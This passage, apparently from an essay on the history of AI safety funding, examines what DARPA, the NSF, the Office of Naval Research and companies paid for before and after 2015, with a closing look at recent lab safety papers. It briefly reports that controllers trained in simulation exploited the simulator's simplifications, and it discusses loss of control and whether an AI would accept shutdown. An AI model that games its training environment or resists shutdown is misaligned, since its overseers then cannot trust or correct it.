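A larger body of work concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. This method works poorly when a mistake could destroy a robot. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define safe reinforcement learning as learning for problems where the system must also perform reasonably well or respect safety limits during training, in use or both. Their overview table lists 37 works dated from 1972 to 2013, 32 of them from 2001 or later. They submitted the survey in December 2013, so neither Bostrom's book nor the 2015 donations can have prompted it.

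Many of the methods in the survey change what the system tries to maximise. García and Fernández borrow an example from Matthias Heger, who in 1994 compared two policies, or ways of choosing actions. Leaving aside a later reward that is the same for both, the first policy earns 311 points on average but sometimes only 44, while the second always earns 310. An ordinary learner chooses the first for its higher average, whereas Heger's method compares the worst outcomes and so chooses the second. The drawback is excessive caution, and the method proved extremely pessimistic when another researcher tested it in a simulated world with cliffs.

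Other methods leave the reward alone and change how the system explores. It might learn from a person's demonstrations before trying anything itself, or ask a teacher for help when it reaches an unfamiliar situation. Researchers used such methods to reduce crashes by computer-controlled helicopters. The survey also mentions that controllers optimised heavily in simulation tended to exploit the simulator's simplifications, and what they had learned then failed in reality. Later safety researchers discussed this problem at length.

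Counting all 37 works probably overstates how much research people did for the sake of safety. García and Fernández say that some of the methods were not originally meant for dangerous tasks but turned out to suit them. In some of the others, "risk" just means that rewards vary a lot. The survey grouped these works into a field after the fact, which can make it seem that more safety research existed at the time than did.

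Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) shows even more clearly how the classification of a paper can change. An ordinary reinforcement learner starts with a reward and works out how to behave, whereas Ng and Russell started with behaviour and tried to work out which reward it was maximising. The problem has no single answer, because any behaviour is optimal if every outcome earns zero. They therefore described the set of rewards that fit the behaviour and gave three algorithms for finding one.

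The abstract of the 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning gives two uses for the technique, teaching machines a skill by example and discovering what a natural system is optimising. Neither has much to do with safety. By 2015 Russell had expressed concerns similar to Bostrom's, and according to GiveWell, Amodei and Steinhardt thought that inverse reinforcement learning might help AI systems learn human values without programmers having to write them out by hand. Later work on the problem therefore counts as AI safety research, although the 2000 paper does not if judged by its stated motives.

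Robustness research before 2015 also included work on attacks against learning systems. Computer scientists had an obvious reason to study these attacks, because spammers reword their messages to get past filters that learn from examples. By the end of 2013, a group from Google and several universities had shown that a neural network could mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice.

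### Robots with morals, and who paid

The US Office of Naval Research funded machine ethics, the study of how machines might make moral decisions. Two of its awards supported *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), which covers the risks, ethics and design of military robots. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the office announced a five-year, $7.5m grant in May 2014 to Tufts, Brown, Yale, Georgetown and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute for research on whether machines could learn to choose right from wrong. The project's website, Tufts University's *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots*, describes a plan to identify the components of human moral competence, model them in robots that deal with people, and demonstrate ways for robots to reason and act ethically.

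The grant averaged $1.5m a year, or 86% of what MIRI and FHI together spent in 2014. Farquhar's total excludes it, which is consistent with his rule, because teaching a military robot ethics is different from preventing a superintelligence from escaping control. The Future of Life Institute listed machine ethics among the topics in its 2015 request for proposals, so at least one of the new donors' intermediaries thought it was close enough to safety research to include, although people may doubt whether moral reasoning belongs under safety at all.

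| Work | Question | Who paid, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | How can an agent carry out orders without doing harm? | University of Washington, Office of Naval Research, NSF |
| Lin and colleagues, 2008 | What risks and ethical problems do military robots raise? | Office of Naval Research |
| Tufts University and partners, from 2014 | Can robots reason and act ethically? | US Department of Defense, through the Office of Naval Research |
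| García and Fernández, 2015 | How can a system learn by trial and error without causing damage? | Spanish economy ministry, European regional development funds, Spain's Innterconecta programme |

These acknowledgements are good evidence that public money reached safety research in the broad sense, but weaker evidence that the funders wanted it. Weld and Etzioni thank the NSF for three grants whose numbers suggest that they date from 1989 to 1993, so the NSF had probably awarded them for the pair's wider research before this paper existed. Academics can often spend part of a general grant on a side interest. The NSF therefore allowed this work to happen, but nothing here indicates that anyone there had chosen safety as a priority.

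The Office of Naval Research deliberately chose to fund work on the safety and ethics of machines. It sponsored a 2008 report that was explicitly about the risks and ethics of robots, and its 2014 grant was for research on robot morality. The navy had a clear practical interest, since it expected to use autonomous machines in war. The office belongs to the same department as DARPA, so it is difficult to argue that American defence funders as a whole regarded safe or ethical behaviour in machines as too strange to pay for. How DARPA and the NSF decided what to fund is a separate matter.

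The table is far too small to support an estimate of total spending. Four works can show that a kind of research existed and had public support, but not how common it was. The García and Fernández row covers only the survey itself, and the dozens of works it discusses had their own funders in several countries.

### Which shortage was real

The number of AI safety papers grew after 2015, but this growth is compatible with almost any level of earlier activity, so it doesn't show that there was little safety research before then. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in research activity from 2015, and the papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh collected increase in number every year from 2016. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh assume that the spread of deep learning partly caused the growth, and more researchers may also have started to use the word "safety" for their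 work.

Search terms have an especially large effect when few papers match them. *A Systematic Literature Review about the impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) looked for papers that combined AI, safety and autonomous vehicles, and ended with a sample of 59. The oldest dates from 1987. The search found nothing from 1991 to 2002, five papers from 2012 and none from 2013. The gap in 2013 probably arose because so few authors used all three terms together that the yearly count depended on a handful of people's choice of words, not because work on the safety of self-driving vehicles stopped for a year. The numbers began to rise steadily in 2014, before the new donors had paid for any research.

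In the narrow sense, the first premise of the undone science argument is well supported. Even if Farquhar missed as much spending as he found, the total for 2014 would be $3.5m, still under 2% of the NSF's budget line for intelligent systems. That easily meets Hess's condition of a low volume of research. GiveWell adds that very little of the attention to these risks came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning, so the shortage was worse than the spending figures alone would indicate.

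For AI safety research in the broad sense, the premise is false, at least if it means that hardly anyone did the research or that public funders refused to pay for it. The weaker claim that the work was scattered is still plausible. García and Fernández complained that safe reinforcement learning had no established way of organising its literature, and people who studied planners, helicopters and military ethics had little reason to read one another's work. Lack of organisation is a real problem for a field, but failing to bring researchers together is a much milder charge against funders than leaving the research undone.

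The funding record therefore suggests a narrower gap than people usually describe. American public agencies paid for research on keeping ordinary software agents and robots from doing harm, but apparently for very little on whether the same methods, or any methods, would work on much more capable machines.

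## How DARPA and the NSF decided what to fund

In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer meeting on "artificial intelligence", the first known use of the term. McCarthy wanted $13,500 for two months, but the foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks. Robert Morison, one of the foundation's directors, wrote in a letter quoted by the Rockefeller Archive Center that the staff found the field hard to grasp and would make only "a modest gamble".

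Historians usually treat the 1956 Dartmouth meeting as the beginning of AI research. The researchers who applied for its funding started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their topics included self-improving machines, which they saw as an interesting research problem, not a danger.

A private donor therefore supported AI under that name before any government agency did. This is only a partial precedent for the later donations to AI safety. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to Dartmouth with a program that could prove theorems in logic. The Air Force had paid for almost all of that work, according to *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), a chapter in the National Research Council's history of American public support for computing. Rockefeller's money mainly covered academics' salaries and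 expenses for one summer. The foundation never did as much for computer science again, because military agencies and companies soon had far more to spend.

### Licklider's office

DARPA, called ARPA until 1972, set up its Information Processing Techniques Office in 1962. President Kennedy had asked for better systems for commanding the armed forces, and the agency's director thought that more basic problems in computing had to be solved first. The office's first head, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, argued that AI was a key to advanced command systems. He funded work on problem solving, language, pattern recognition, theorem proving and robots. From the 1960s through the 1990s, DARPA provided most of the American funding for AI.

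*The Organization of Federal Support* (1999), another chapter of the National Research Council's history, explains how the office chose its projects. Programme managers, usually academics on two-year appointments, relied on internal reviews and their own judgement rather than peer review. A new programme generally needed approval only from the head of the office and the director of the agency. Managers looked for tenfold improvements and left smaller advances to the armed services. They also preferred to fund teams. Robert Taylor, who took over the office in 1966, could not remember ever funding one person's work and thought individuals could find money elsewhere.

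The managers concentrated the money in a few centres, first MIT, the Carnegie Institute of Technology and Stanford, and later the Stanford Research Institute. Contracts ran for several years and often left the details to the researchers. For example, MIT's Project MAC, which mainly aimed to let many people share one computer, spent about a third of its $2.3m annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Managers judged the results by drawing on their own knowledge of the field and by holding annual meetings where the contractors presented and debated their work.

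This system favoured ambitious questions about what machines could do, especially those that interested people at the chosen centres. It was worse for anyone who worked alone or elsewhere, and researchers trained at a centre got little help from DARPA to continue that work at another university. The head of the office could also pick his successor, which kept the office's aims consistent but made it less likely that someone with very different interests would take over.

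The office was probably not to blame for the lack of research on controlling intelligent machines in these years. McCarthy, Newell and Marvin Minsky of MIT saw their institutions' research in the first 10 to 15 years as essentially free from demands for immediate applications. If they had wanted to study control, they could probably have used DARPA's money. This counts against the fourth premise of the undone science argument, at least for the 1960s, though it may only mean that the machines of the time were too limited for the question to seem urgent.

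### The demand for military relevance

The researchers had less freedom after 1969. Lawrence Roberts, the new head of the computing office, gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line, which brought closer scrutiny from the Defense Department and Congress. In the same year, as opposition to the Vietnam War grew, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment. It barred the department from funding research that had no direct and apparent link to a specific military function.

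The amendment did not last long, and some managers thought they could satisfy it by rewriting their project descriptions. But the amendment and the political mood behind it made funders less willing to wait for results. Defence funding for mathematics and computer science reached a two-decade low in 1975. The NSF took over some of the basic research. Its computing office raised its spending on such work from $4.1m in 1971 to $9m in 1973, but this only partly made up for the cuts.

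Robotics also lost funding. In 1973 James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician with no expertise in AI, wrote a sceptical survey of the field for Britain's science research council. The Defense Department then had a panel assess DARPA's own programme, and the agency moved money from robotics to research with a defined mission. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had committed heavily to robotics. Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, denied that Lighthill's report had affected the United States at all. George Heilmeier, an industrial research manager who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wanted AI researchers to produce something useful.

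Speech recognition at first benefited from the manager's independence. Roberts started a programme on it in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, whose chairman, by Roberts's account, said that making a computer understand human speech was impossible. He committed $3m a year for five years. One of the resulting systems, Harpy, came close to the original goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had fully worked out beforehand how to test the systems. After a dispute over the tests, DARPA ended the programme instead of funding a planned second five years. A manager could therefore fund a goal that eminent scientists thought impossible, but the funding would continue only if other people accepted the result as a success.

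### Strategic Computing

DARPA announced the Strategic Computing programme in 1983, partly in response to fears that Japan was overtaking the American computer industry, and planned to spend $1bn on it over ten years. Three demonstration projects were meant to interest the armed services in AI: an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving land vehicle and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

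The Strategic Computing programme raised federal spending on AI and shifted it towards applied research. Funding for applied research tripled in four years, according to National Research Council figures that include the programme.

| Federal funding for AI research | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $44.1m | $86m |
| Applied research | $61.5m | $188m |
| Applied research as a share of the total | 58% | 69% |
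| DARPA's share of the total | 73% | 68% |

Funding for basic research also nearly doubled despite the turn to applications, with much of the increase coming from agencies other than the Defense Department. The council warns that the labels were somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence, so the exact shares matter less than the general direction.

The programme especially benefited work on expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), speech, vision and parallel computers. It also benefited the defence industry, since more than 20 of its 30 main contractors for software or AI were established defence firms. Researchers who wanted to understand intelligence in general benefited less, and some called the 1980s "years of distraction" because the demonstrations tied them to overly concrete promises.

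Other computer scientists worried that their research might one day allow a robot to fire a weapon by itself, but they had no obvious place to study that risk within the demonstrations. Reliability did matter to all three projects, but as part of making the machine do its job. A pilot, for example, can't use an assistant that often gives wrong answers.

### Scores

DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech research in 1984. To avoid another dispute, managers and researchers agreed on the tests in advance. DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, held annual evaluations in which every team attempted the same tasks with the same test material. Companies and universities from several countries took part, and participants quickly adopted whatever worked best. The council thinks this may also have narrowed the range of approaches, and critics saw it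 as a sign that DARPA had become less interested in basic research. The agency's basic research budget for the information sciences did fall, from $35m in 1991 to $22m in 1996.

Common tests favour abilities that researchers can measure on a sample of ordinary cases, and they make rare failures look unimportant. A system that handles 999 of 1,000 cases correctly scores 99.9%, whether its one error is a misheard word or a mistaken order to fire a weapon. A funder could design a test that gave dangerous errors more weight, but somebody would first have to define those errors and collect examples. Doing so is possible for a self-driving vehicle but much harder for a machine that does not yet exist.

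### From an idea to a call

DARPA managers in the years just before 2015 worked more formally than Licklider had. *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation* (Ranka, 2019) describes the process from the point of view of a programme manager who worked at the agency from 2008 to 2013.

1. *Find a problem.* The manager asks what national security requires, why current methods fall short and what the laws of physics would allow.
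2. *Try the idea cheaply.* A short project called a "seedling" gathers evidence that at least one approach might work.
3. *Win approval.* The manager has to persuade the agency's director, which can take anything from a few weeks to years.
4. *Publish a call.* The document, a Broad Agency Announcement, gives the goals, the measures of success and the rules. Companies and universities usually have 45 to 60 days to reply.
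5. *Choose the teams.* The manager and a group of government experts typically spend two months evaluating the proposals.
6. *Judge the results.* Most programmes last four to six years. The directors compare progress with the original measures, and can end a programme or give it more money.

To win approval, the manager must answer eight questions that Heilmeier devised, listed in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*: what the objective is, how people do the task today, what is new, who would care, what the risks are, how much the work will cost, how long it will take, and which mid-term and final "exams" would show success.

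Suppose a manager in 2010 had wanted to find out whether a highly capable AI would let its operators switch it off. Explaining current practice would have been easy, because there was almost none. Saying who cared would have been harder, since no armed service had such a system. Setting the exams would have been hardest, because nobody could build the machine to be tested. Ranka also says that a programme ending in only a paper or a presentation has not proved what is possible, and much of the early work on loss of control was on paper. A manager who instead proposed drones that reliably handed control back to a person could have answered all eight questions. The procedure was therefore open to work on AI safety in the broad sense but not well suited to work on it in the narrow sense.

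Strangeness alone can't have kept DARPA from funding research on loss of control. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) reports that in the 1970s the agency funded research into using telepathy and psychokinesis for espionage. DARPA had also funded work on a "mechanical elephant" to carry loads through the jungles of Vietnam, until a director cancelled it as a "damn fool" project. Ranka estimates that only five or ten programmes in a hundred meet their goals and get used. DARPA could evidently have afforded a small, speculative programme on loss of control. But telepathy would have been useful to spies if it had worked, whereas research on loss of control offered the armed forces protection from a problem they did not yet have.

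Perhaps nobody with the power to start such a programme thought of it. Outsiders had to interest a manager, and in 2016 DARPA advised small businesses to explain how their idea fitted the manager's existing programmes. The Congressional Research Service describes a concern that managers recruit new managers from their own networks, which could limit the range of ideas. But convincing one manager might have been enough, because so few other people had to agree.

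### Panels of peers

The NSF had no division for computing when it opened. It set up its first computing office in 1962, but for years it spent most of its computing budget on machines for universities, including $11.3m of $12.8m in 1967. By 1977 it had become the largest federal funder of basic research in computer science, and it increased its support for intelligent systems as DARPA's support for basic AI declined. Its spending on information, robotics and intelligent systems rose from $17m in 1987 to $31m in 1996.

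NSF programme managers have much less discretion than DARPA's. According to the Congressional Research Service, they generally inherit existing programmes and choose proposals mainly by the review panel's ranking. The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) adds that the NSF has mainly given smaller awards to individual researchers and deliberately spread them among many universities. An academic working alone outside universities like MIT and Stanford was therefore better off applying to the NSF, as long as the reviewers recognised that the question was good.

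Proposals on a topic with no established reviewers are hard to evaluate. A 2010 proposal on loss of control would probably have gone to an existing AI programme, whose reviewers were experts in areas such as planning or vision. They could have checked its mathematics, but few could have said whether it was good research on loss of control, because hardly anyone had done any. They would have looked for what made proposals convincing in their own fields, such as a working system or an improvement on a known method.

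Disagreement among reviewers would have hurt the proposal too. If four reviewers score proposals out of five, a conventional project that all four rate at 4 averages 4, while one that two rate at 5 and two at 1 averages 3. Panels also discuss proposals, so the ranking doesn't depend only on scores. But if there is money only for the proposals near the top, the conventional project will usually win.

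This account is based on the NSF's procedure, not on evidence from actual applications. The foundation keeps declined proposals confidential, so outsiders can't count how many concerned loss of control, and there may have been very few.

New topics sometimes get through peer review. By 1955 the NSF was funding recursion theory, the study of what can be computed in principle, although it had no computing programme yet. The funding came from its mathematics programme, where reviewers could recognise a sound proof. Similarly, researchers on safe learning could apply to a machine learning panel, and someone who framed a question about control as a problem in logic might have found qualified reviewers among logicians. The applicant would have had to choose the part of the question that an existing field could assess.

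A researcher could also try another agency. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research both declined to fund Michael Stonebraker's work on relational databases because the Defense Department was already supporting other database research. The NSF and two other military offices paid for it instead, and the relational approach became the dominant way to design databases. AI safety would count as systematically neglected only if the obstacles at different agencies had something in common. One plausible common factor is that both DARPA and the NSF relied on someone being able to recognise success. DARPA needed a test for it and the NSF needed experienced reviewers, and research on loss of control had very few of either.

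### "One small problem"

Calls for proposals are better evidence of what funders wanted than the acknowledgements in papers, because agencies write the calls before anyone has done the work. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined calls issued between late 2007 and late 2023. They downloaded 46,175 from the US government's grants website and kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department. After discarding non-PDF files, mostly budgets, worksheets and templates, they had 7,187 documents.

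Widder and colleagues used three computational tools to decide what to read. A search engine found keywords, a clustering program grouped calls with nearly identical titles, usually from the same programme in different years, and a topic model sorted passages into 40 themes. They then closely read calls from three recurring programmes of basic research. They also searched DARPA's calls for "AI" and selected documents from the 101 results, which dated from 2010 to 2023.

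They found that the calls often followed the same pattern, which they named "one small problem". The writer praises a method, admits that it has a limitation and asks for research to remove it, usually so that the method will work in realistic conditions. The method's failure thus becomes a reason to spend more on the same line of research. In a 2011 call, for example, the limitation was that game theory described "emotionless geniuses" and not ordinary people. Over time, the problems that the calls described became more specific to machine learning.

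Widder and colleagues studied how these calls draw academics into military work, but their examples also help to show that in many cases the department treated unsafe behaviour as both a research question and an obstacle to deployment. In 2010, DARPA called for a camera that could recognise suspicious activity and explain its reasoning by showing the relevant video. Explaining a system's reasoning is AI safety in the broad sense, although the purpose here was surveillance. A 2022 call for more dependable learning systems described trust as essential to the adoption of autonomous machines. Such a call could produce useful safety research, even if the department funded it to get the machines into service.

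Funding calls sometimes treated unreliability as a reason to avoid a method. Calls from 2017 and 2018 cited the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, and several told applicants not to use it. By about 2020, calls presented deep learning as inevitable while still listing its faults.

The "one small problem" approach leaves less room to ask whether a machine should be built at all, because the call already assumes that somebody will use it. It also leaves less room to ask what happens if a machine works very well but pursues the wrong goal, like Bostrom's paperclip factory. The faults in the published examples are mostly failures of ability, such as being fooled by small changes or coping badly with new situations.

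This study supports only cautious conclusions. Widder and colleagues present their analysis as indicative, not as a survey of the whole collection, so it does not show what share of calls dealt with safety. They write as critics of American militarism, and someone looking for safety research might have picked different passages. Calls also describe what an agency hopes to fund, not which proposals won. The collection begins in 2007, and most of the examples about fragility and trust date from after 2014, so they are weak evidence about the period when safety research was supposedly undone. A better test would be to count the calls in the same collection from before 2015 that asked for verification, safe learning or human control.

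### Verified software and autonomous weapons

Public agencies had long paid to make computers dependable. NASA worked on verifying programs and on machines that keep running after a part fails. The computer in its Saturn V rocket had triple redundancy, with voting circuits that could outvote a faulty component. In 1984 the Office of the Secretary of Defense spent $60m on software techniques meant to improve productivity and reliability, more than the $44.1m the whole federal government spent on basic AI research that year. The share of the $60m that went to reliability alone is unknown.

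Verification continued to attract money. In 2012 DARPA began its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, in which researchers wrote software for vehicles, including a small drone and an unmanned helicopter, and proved mathematically that important parts of it met their specifications. This was AI safety in the broad sense, although the main aim was to keep out hackers. The programme suited DARPA's procedure unusually well because the armed forces already owned the vehicles and there was an obvious way to test the software, which was to let a team of experts try to break in.

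These programmes are further evidence that American funders did not ignore safety in general. They are weaker evidence that funders addressed loss of control, because a proof only shows that a program meets its specification, and the factory's program might do that perfectly. Verification would still help keep a capable AI within limits that people had stated correctly, but somebody also has to study how to choose the specification.

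The Pentagon came closer to that question in November 2012, when it issued a directive on autonomous weapons. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing to reduce the chance of unintended attacks, and senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before use. The department that includes DARPA had therefore recognised that a machine might act against its operators' intentions more than two years before the Future of Life Institute's open letter. However, the directive set rules for developing and using weapons and did not create a research budget. It could encourage managers to fund better testing of the weapons they expected to have, but it gave them little reason to study far more capable machines.

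## What companies had reason to study

Economists have argued since the 1950s that companies leave undone much research that would benefit society by more than it costs. Richard Nelson made this argument about basic research in a 1959 article, and *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) extended it to invention in general. If they were right, companies might have neglected some kinds of AI safety research even if their executives had taken the subject seriously.

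### Who keeps the benefit

The argument concerns appropriability, the degree to which whoever pays for research can keep its benefits. It has four premises.

1. *Research produces information, which is cheap to share.* Society gains most when everyone can use a result freely, but a company earns nothing from giving it away.
2. *The company that paid can keep only part of the benefit.* Products reveal how they work, and employees take their knowledge to other firms. Patents help only partly. Suppose tests show that a metal resists heat. To keep the full benefit, the discoverer would have to charge everyone who used the metal for that reason, as well as any inventor who went on to test similar metals.
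3. *Research is risky, and companies can't fully insure against failure.* An insured laboratory would have less reason to succeed. A large company can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.
4. *A company funds only the research from which it expects to profit.*

Companies will therefore do less research than would be best for society. The shortfall is greatest in basic research, because its results mainly help other researchers. Arrow concluded that governments or other bodies that don't seek a profit would have to pay for some of it, and mentioned private philanthropy as a possible source of money for research institutes.

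Suppose a safety result costs 3 to produce and is worth 10 to society, including 1 to the company that produces it. Society would gain 7, but the company would lose 2, so it wouldn't do the research. More generally, if a result is worth *V* to society, costs *C*, and the company keeps a share *s* of the value, society benefits when *V* > *C*, but the company profits only when *sV* > *C*. With a cost of 3 and a share of one tenth, companies would leave undone any project worth between 3 and 30 to society.

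Companies could in principle solve the problem by sharing the cost. If ten companies would each gain 1 unit from the result, they could pay 0.3 units each and all profit. But any one of them would do better by letting the other nine pay. A chapter on economics in the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes a similar difficulty with technical standards, which are most valuable when everybody uses them but may not repay the firm that designs them. A shared test of whether AI systems accept correction from their operators would have the same problem.

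*Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) used a model and data on French companies between 2000 and 2006 to estimate that firms' decisions did not account for 68% of the benefits that basic research spread across industries. The model also implied that companies did too much applied research. A firm can therefore spend heavily on research and still neglect questions whose answers would mostly help other people. The paper did not study AI safety, so the 68% figure is not an estimate of the shortfall there.

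In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of what he had written in his early papers, but he objected to explaining universities and public laboratories merely as a response to market failures. They have their own traditions and ways of choosing problems. His objection matters for the history of AI safety because showing that companies had little to gain from research on loss of control doesn't explain why academics and public agencies also did so little of it.

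### When safety pays

The company in the example loses money because it keeps only a tenth of the benefit, and it would lose the same amount on any other research with those numbers. Some safety research is much more profitable. If hospitals refuse to buy a system until its output no longer contains made-up facts, the company can sell to them once it solves the problem. If it then keeps 4 of the 10 instead of 1, it makes a profit of 1 and has an ordinary business reason to do the work.

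Protecting a brand can have the same effect. Suppose the company has a 10% chance of a scandal that would cost it 30, and the research would remove that risk. The expected saving of 3, added to the original benefit of 1, more than covers the cost of the research. A change in the law can also raise the company's share, as the Orphan Drug Act did for treatments of rare diseases.

Companies do some research without a product in mind. The National Research Council's economics chapter lists several reasons, such as keeping up with the scientific frontier and understanding rivals' technology. A firm with many lines of business is also more likely to find a use for an unexpected result. Nelson's 1959 example, which Akcigit and colleagues quote, was the chemical company Du Pont, which let Wallace Carothers study long-chain molecules with no particular practical aim. His work led to nylon. The French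 data fit this explanation, since companies active in more industries put a larger share of their research money into basic work.

However, a company's financial interest in avoiding disaster is limited, because its owners can't lose more than the company is worth. If a company worth 10 could cause a disaster that would cost society 1,000, research that cut the probability of the disaster by one percentage point would be worth 10 to society but at most 0.1 to the owners. The figures are invented, but they show why profit is a weak motive for research on loss of control. The owners would presumably also want to survive, which gives them a good non-financial reason to pay for the research.

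Competition can also make safety research more expensive. The National Research Council notes that when being first is very valuable, firms organise their research for speed. If a safety project costs 3 and the company would keep 4 of the benefit, it has a business reason to go ahead, but not if the project also delays a product at a cost of 2.

### IBM's quick moron

IBM gave AI important early support. Nathaniel Rochester, one of the four people who proposed the Dartmouth meeting, worked there, and IBM employees built programs to play checkers and chess and prove geometry theorems. The company's interest then cooled. According to the National Research Council, an internal report in about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI, although some work on games continued.

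*Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, a column from the Taiwanese university NCCU, quotes Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think* on IBM's chess project. IBM had justified the project as a way to show businesspeople that computers could solve difficult problems, but stockholders complained that the company was wasting money on games. Sales executives also worried that customers would find intelligent machines too threatening to buy. They responded with a campaign that presented the computer as a "quick moron" that could do only what people told it to.

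If McCorduck's account is right, IBM had a commercial reason to care about the fear of intelligent machines, and dealt with it by advertising. This weakens the idea that companies will study safety to protect their brands, because a brand benefits when customers believe a product is safe, and persuading them can be cheaper than finding out whether it is. The slogan also made research on control seem unnecessary, although a machine can do harm while following its instructions, as in Weld and Etzioni's example of a program that deletes files.

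IBM kept working on AI that it might be able to sell. It continued to invest in speech recognition after DARPA ended its first large programme on the subject in the 1970s. This fits Nelson and Arrow's argument fairly well, since a company is more likely to keep the benefits of a dictation program than those of a general theory of intelligence.

### Expert systems and after

Many companies returned to AI in the 1980s, when they bought or built expert systems. Many hoped to preserve the knowledge of skilled employees who were about to retire or lose their jobs. Digital Equipment Corporation used a system from Carnegie Mellon University to configure its VAX computers. Many companies reported substantial returns, according to the National Research Council. Others found the systems "brittle", because a small change in knowledge or practice could make them obsolete.

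A company had good reason to care about brittleness in its own expert systems, because it bore the consequences of their mistakes. But it could limit a system to a narrow task or stop using it, without solving the general problem of unreliable AI. Some users also switched from the term "expert systems" to "knowledge-based systems", because the old name overstated what the systems could do.

Universities had different reasons to work on these programs. The Stanford team behind MYCIN, a program that helped doctors diagnose blood infections, also wrote TEIRESIAS, which showed users the basis of MYCIN's reasoning. This was transparency research, and so AI safety research in the broad sense. One academic example doesn't show that companies did no such work, particularly since much of what they built was proprietary.

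Patents give a rough idea of what companies hoped to keep for themselves. American patents in AI, expert systems and neural networks rose from fewer than 20 in 1988 to more than 120 in 1996, and private firms held the vast majority of AI-related patents. A general finding about how to control machines would have been hard to patent and even harder to charge for.

Some questions about how a machine should behave towards people did have commercial value. In 1993 Microsoft's researchers began the Lumiere project, which estimated when a computer user needed help and how likely they were to mind an interruption. The project became the basis of the assistant in Office 97. Some of the researchers had worked on related problems in NASA-sponsored projects while they were students at Stanford, so Microsoft also benefited from publicly funded research.

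Companies had therefore studied parts of AI safety, broadly defined, well before 2015. Google's part in the 2013 work on fooling neural networks is another example. None of this research concerned loss of control, which had not yet given any customer reason to complain.

The first well-known sign of company interest in the larger risk came from DeepMind's sellers, when Google bought the company for $400 million in early 2014. DeepMind required Google to create an ethics review board to oversee the safety of the technology, as the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?* reported at the time. Google wanted the firm's researchers and software, which gave the sellers some power to set conditions.

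A company that agrees to an ethics board is promising oversight, which needn't lead to any research. DeepMind's demand for one came a year before the Future of Life Institute's open letter and Musk's donation, so neither can have prompted it. The demand also suggests a motive that Nelson and Arrow leave out by treating a company as a single investor. The people who run a laboratory may care about a risk for their own reasons, and if their skills are scarce enough, the company may have to act on their concerns.

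### What the laboratories publish now

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful evidence on recent company research. It covers 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers found most of them by searching a public research database for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", and added others from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

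Strauss and colleagues then sorted the papers in three steps. First, they kept only papers whose title or abstract contained a keyword such as "safety", "bias", "testing" or "alignment", which removed about half. Next, they used an OpenAI language model to filter out papers that didn't really deal with safety or reliability, leaving 1,178. Finally, they used a language model to put each of these into exactly one of eight categories, based on its title and abstract. They name different versions of the model in different places, which would make the classification hard to repeat exactly.

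Companies produced 383 of the 1,178 safety papers, or 33%. The figure rises to 37% if each institution gets credit only for its share of a paper's authors. With the same adjustment, safety made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities.

These figures don't give industry's share of the whole field, because the sample leaves out every other university and all the non-profit institutes. The citation counts also depend heavily on a few famous papers. For one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, the data include only an earlier version without those citations. But on this measure, leading AI companies gave safety slightly more of their attention than leading universities did, which is good evidence against the claim that the companies now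 ignore it.

Most of the companies' safety papers were about alignment, or about testing and evaluating models, usually before release. Strauss and colleagues define alignment broadly enough to include making a system "functional, helpful, and harmless". A company would want to do much of that anyway, since few people will pay for a chatbot that ignores their instructions. Ethics and bias were far more prominent in the universities' work. The companies published little on policy or on the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, even as agents became popular products.

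Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words related to particular risks and settings. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, shows that the companies neglected some more than others.

| Topic of paper | Universities | Companies | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 13% |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 20% |
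| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 24% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 27% |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 | 7 | 32% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 46% |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |

Customers are most obviously willing to pay for accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, and the companies wrote almost half of the papers on it. They wrote very few on misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer. This is roughly what one would expect from Nelson and Arrow's argument. The numbers are small, though, and the companies' low share of papers on medicine could also be because several of these universities have medical schools.

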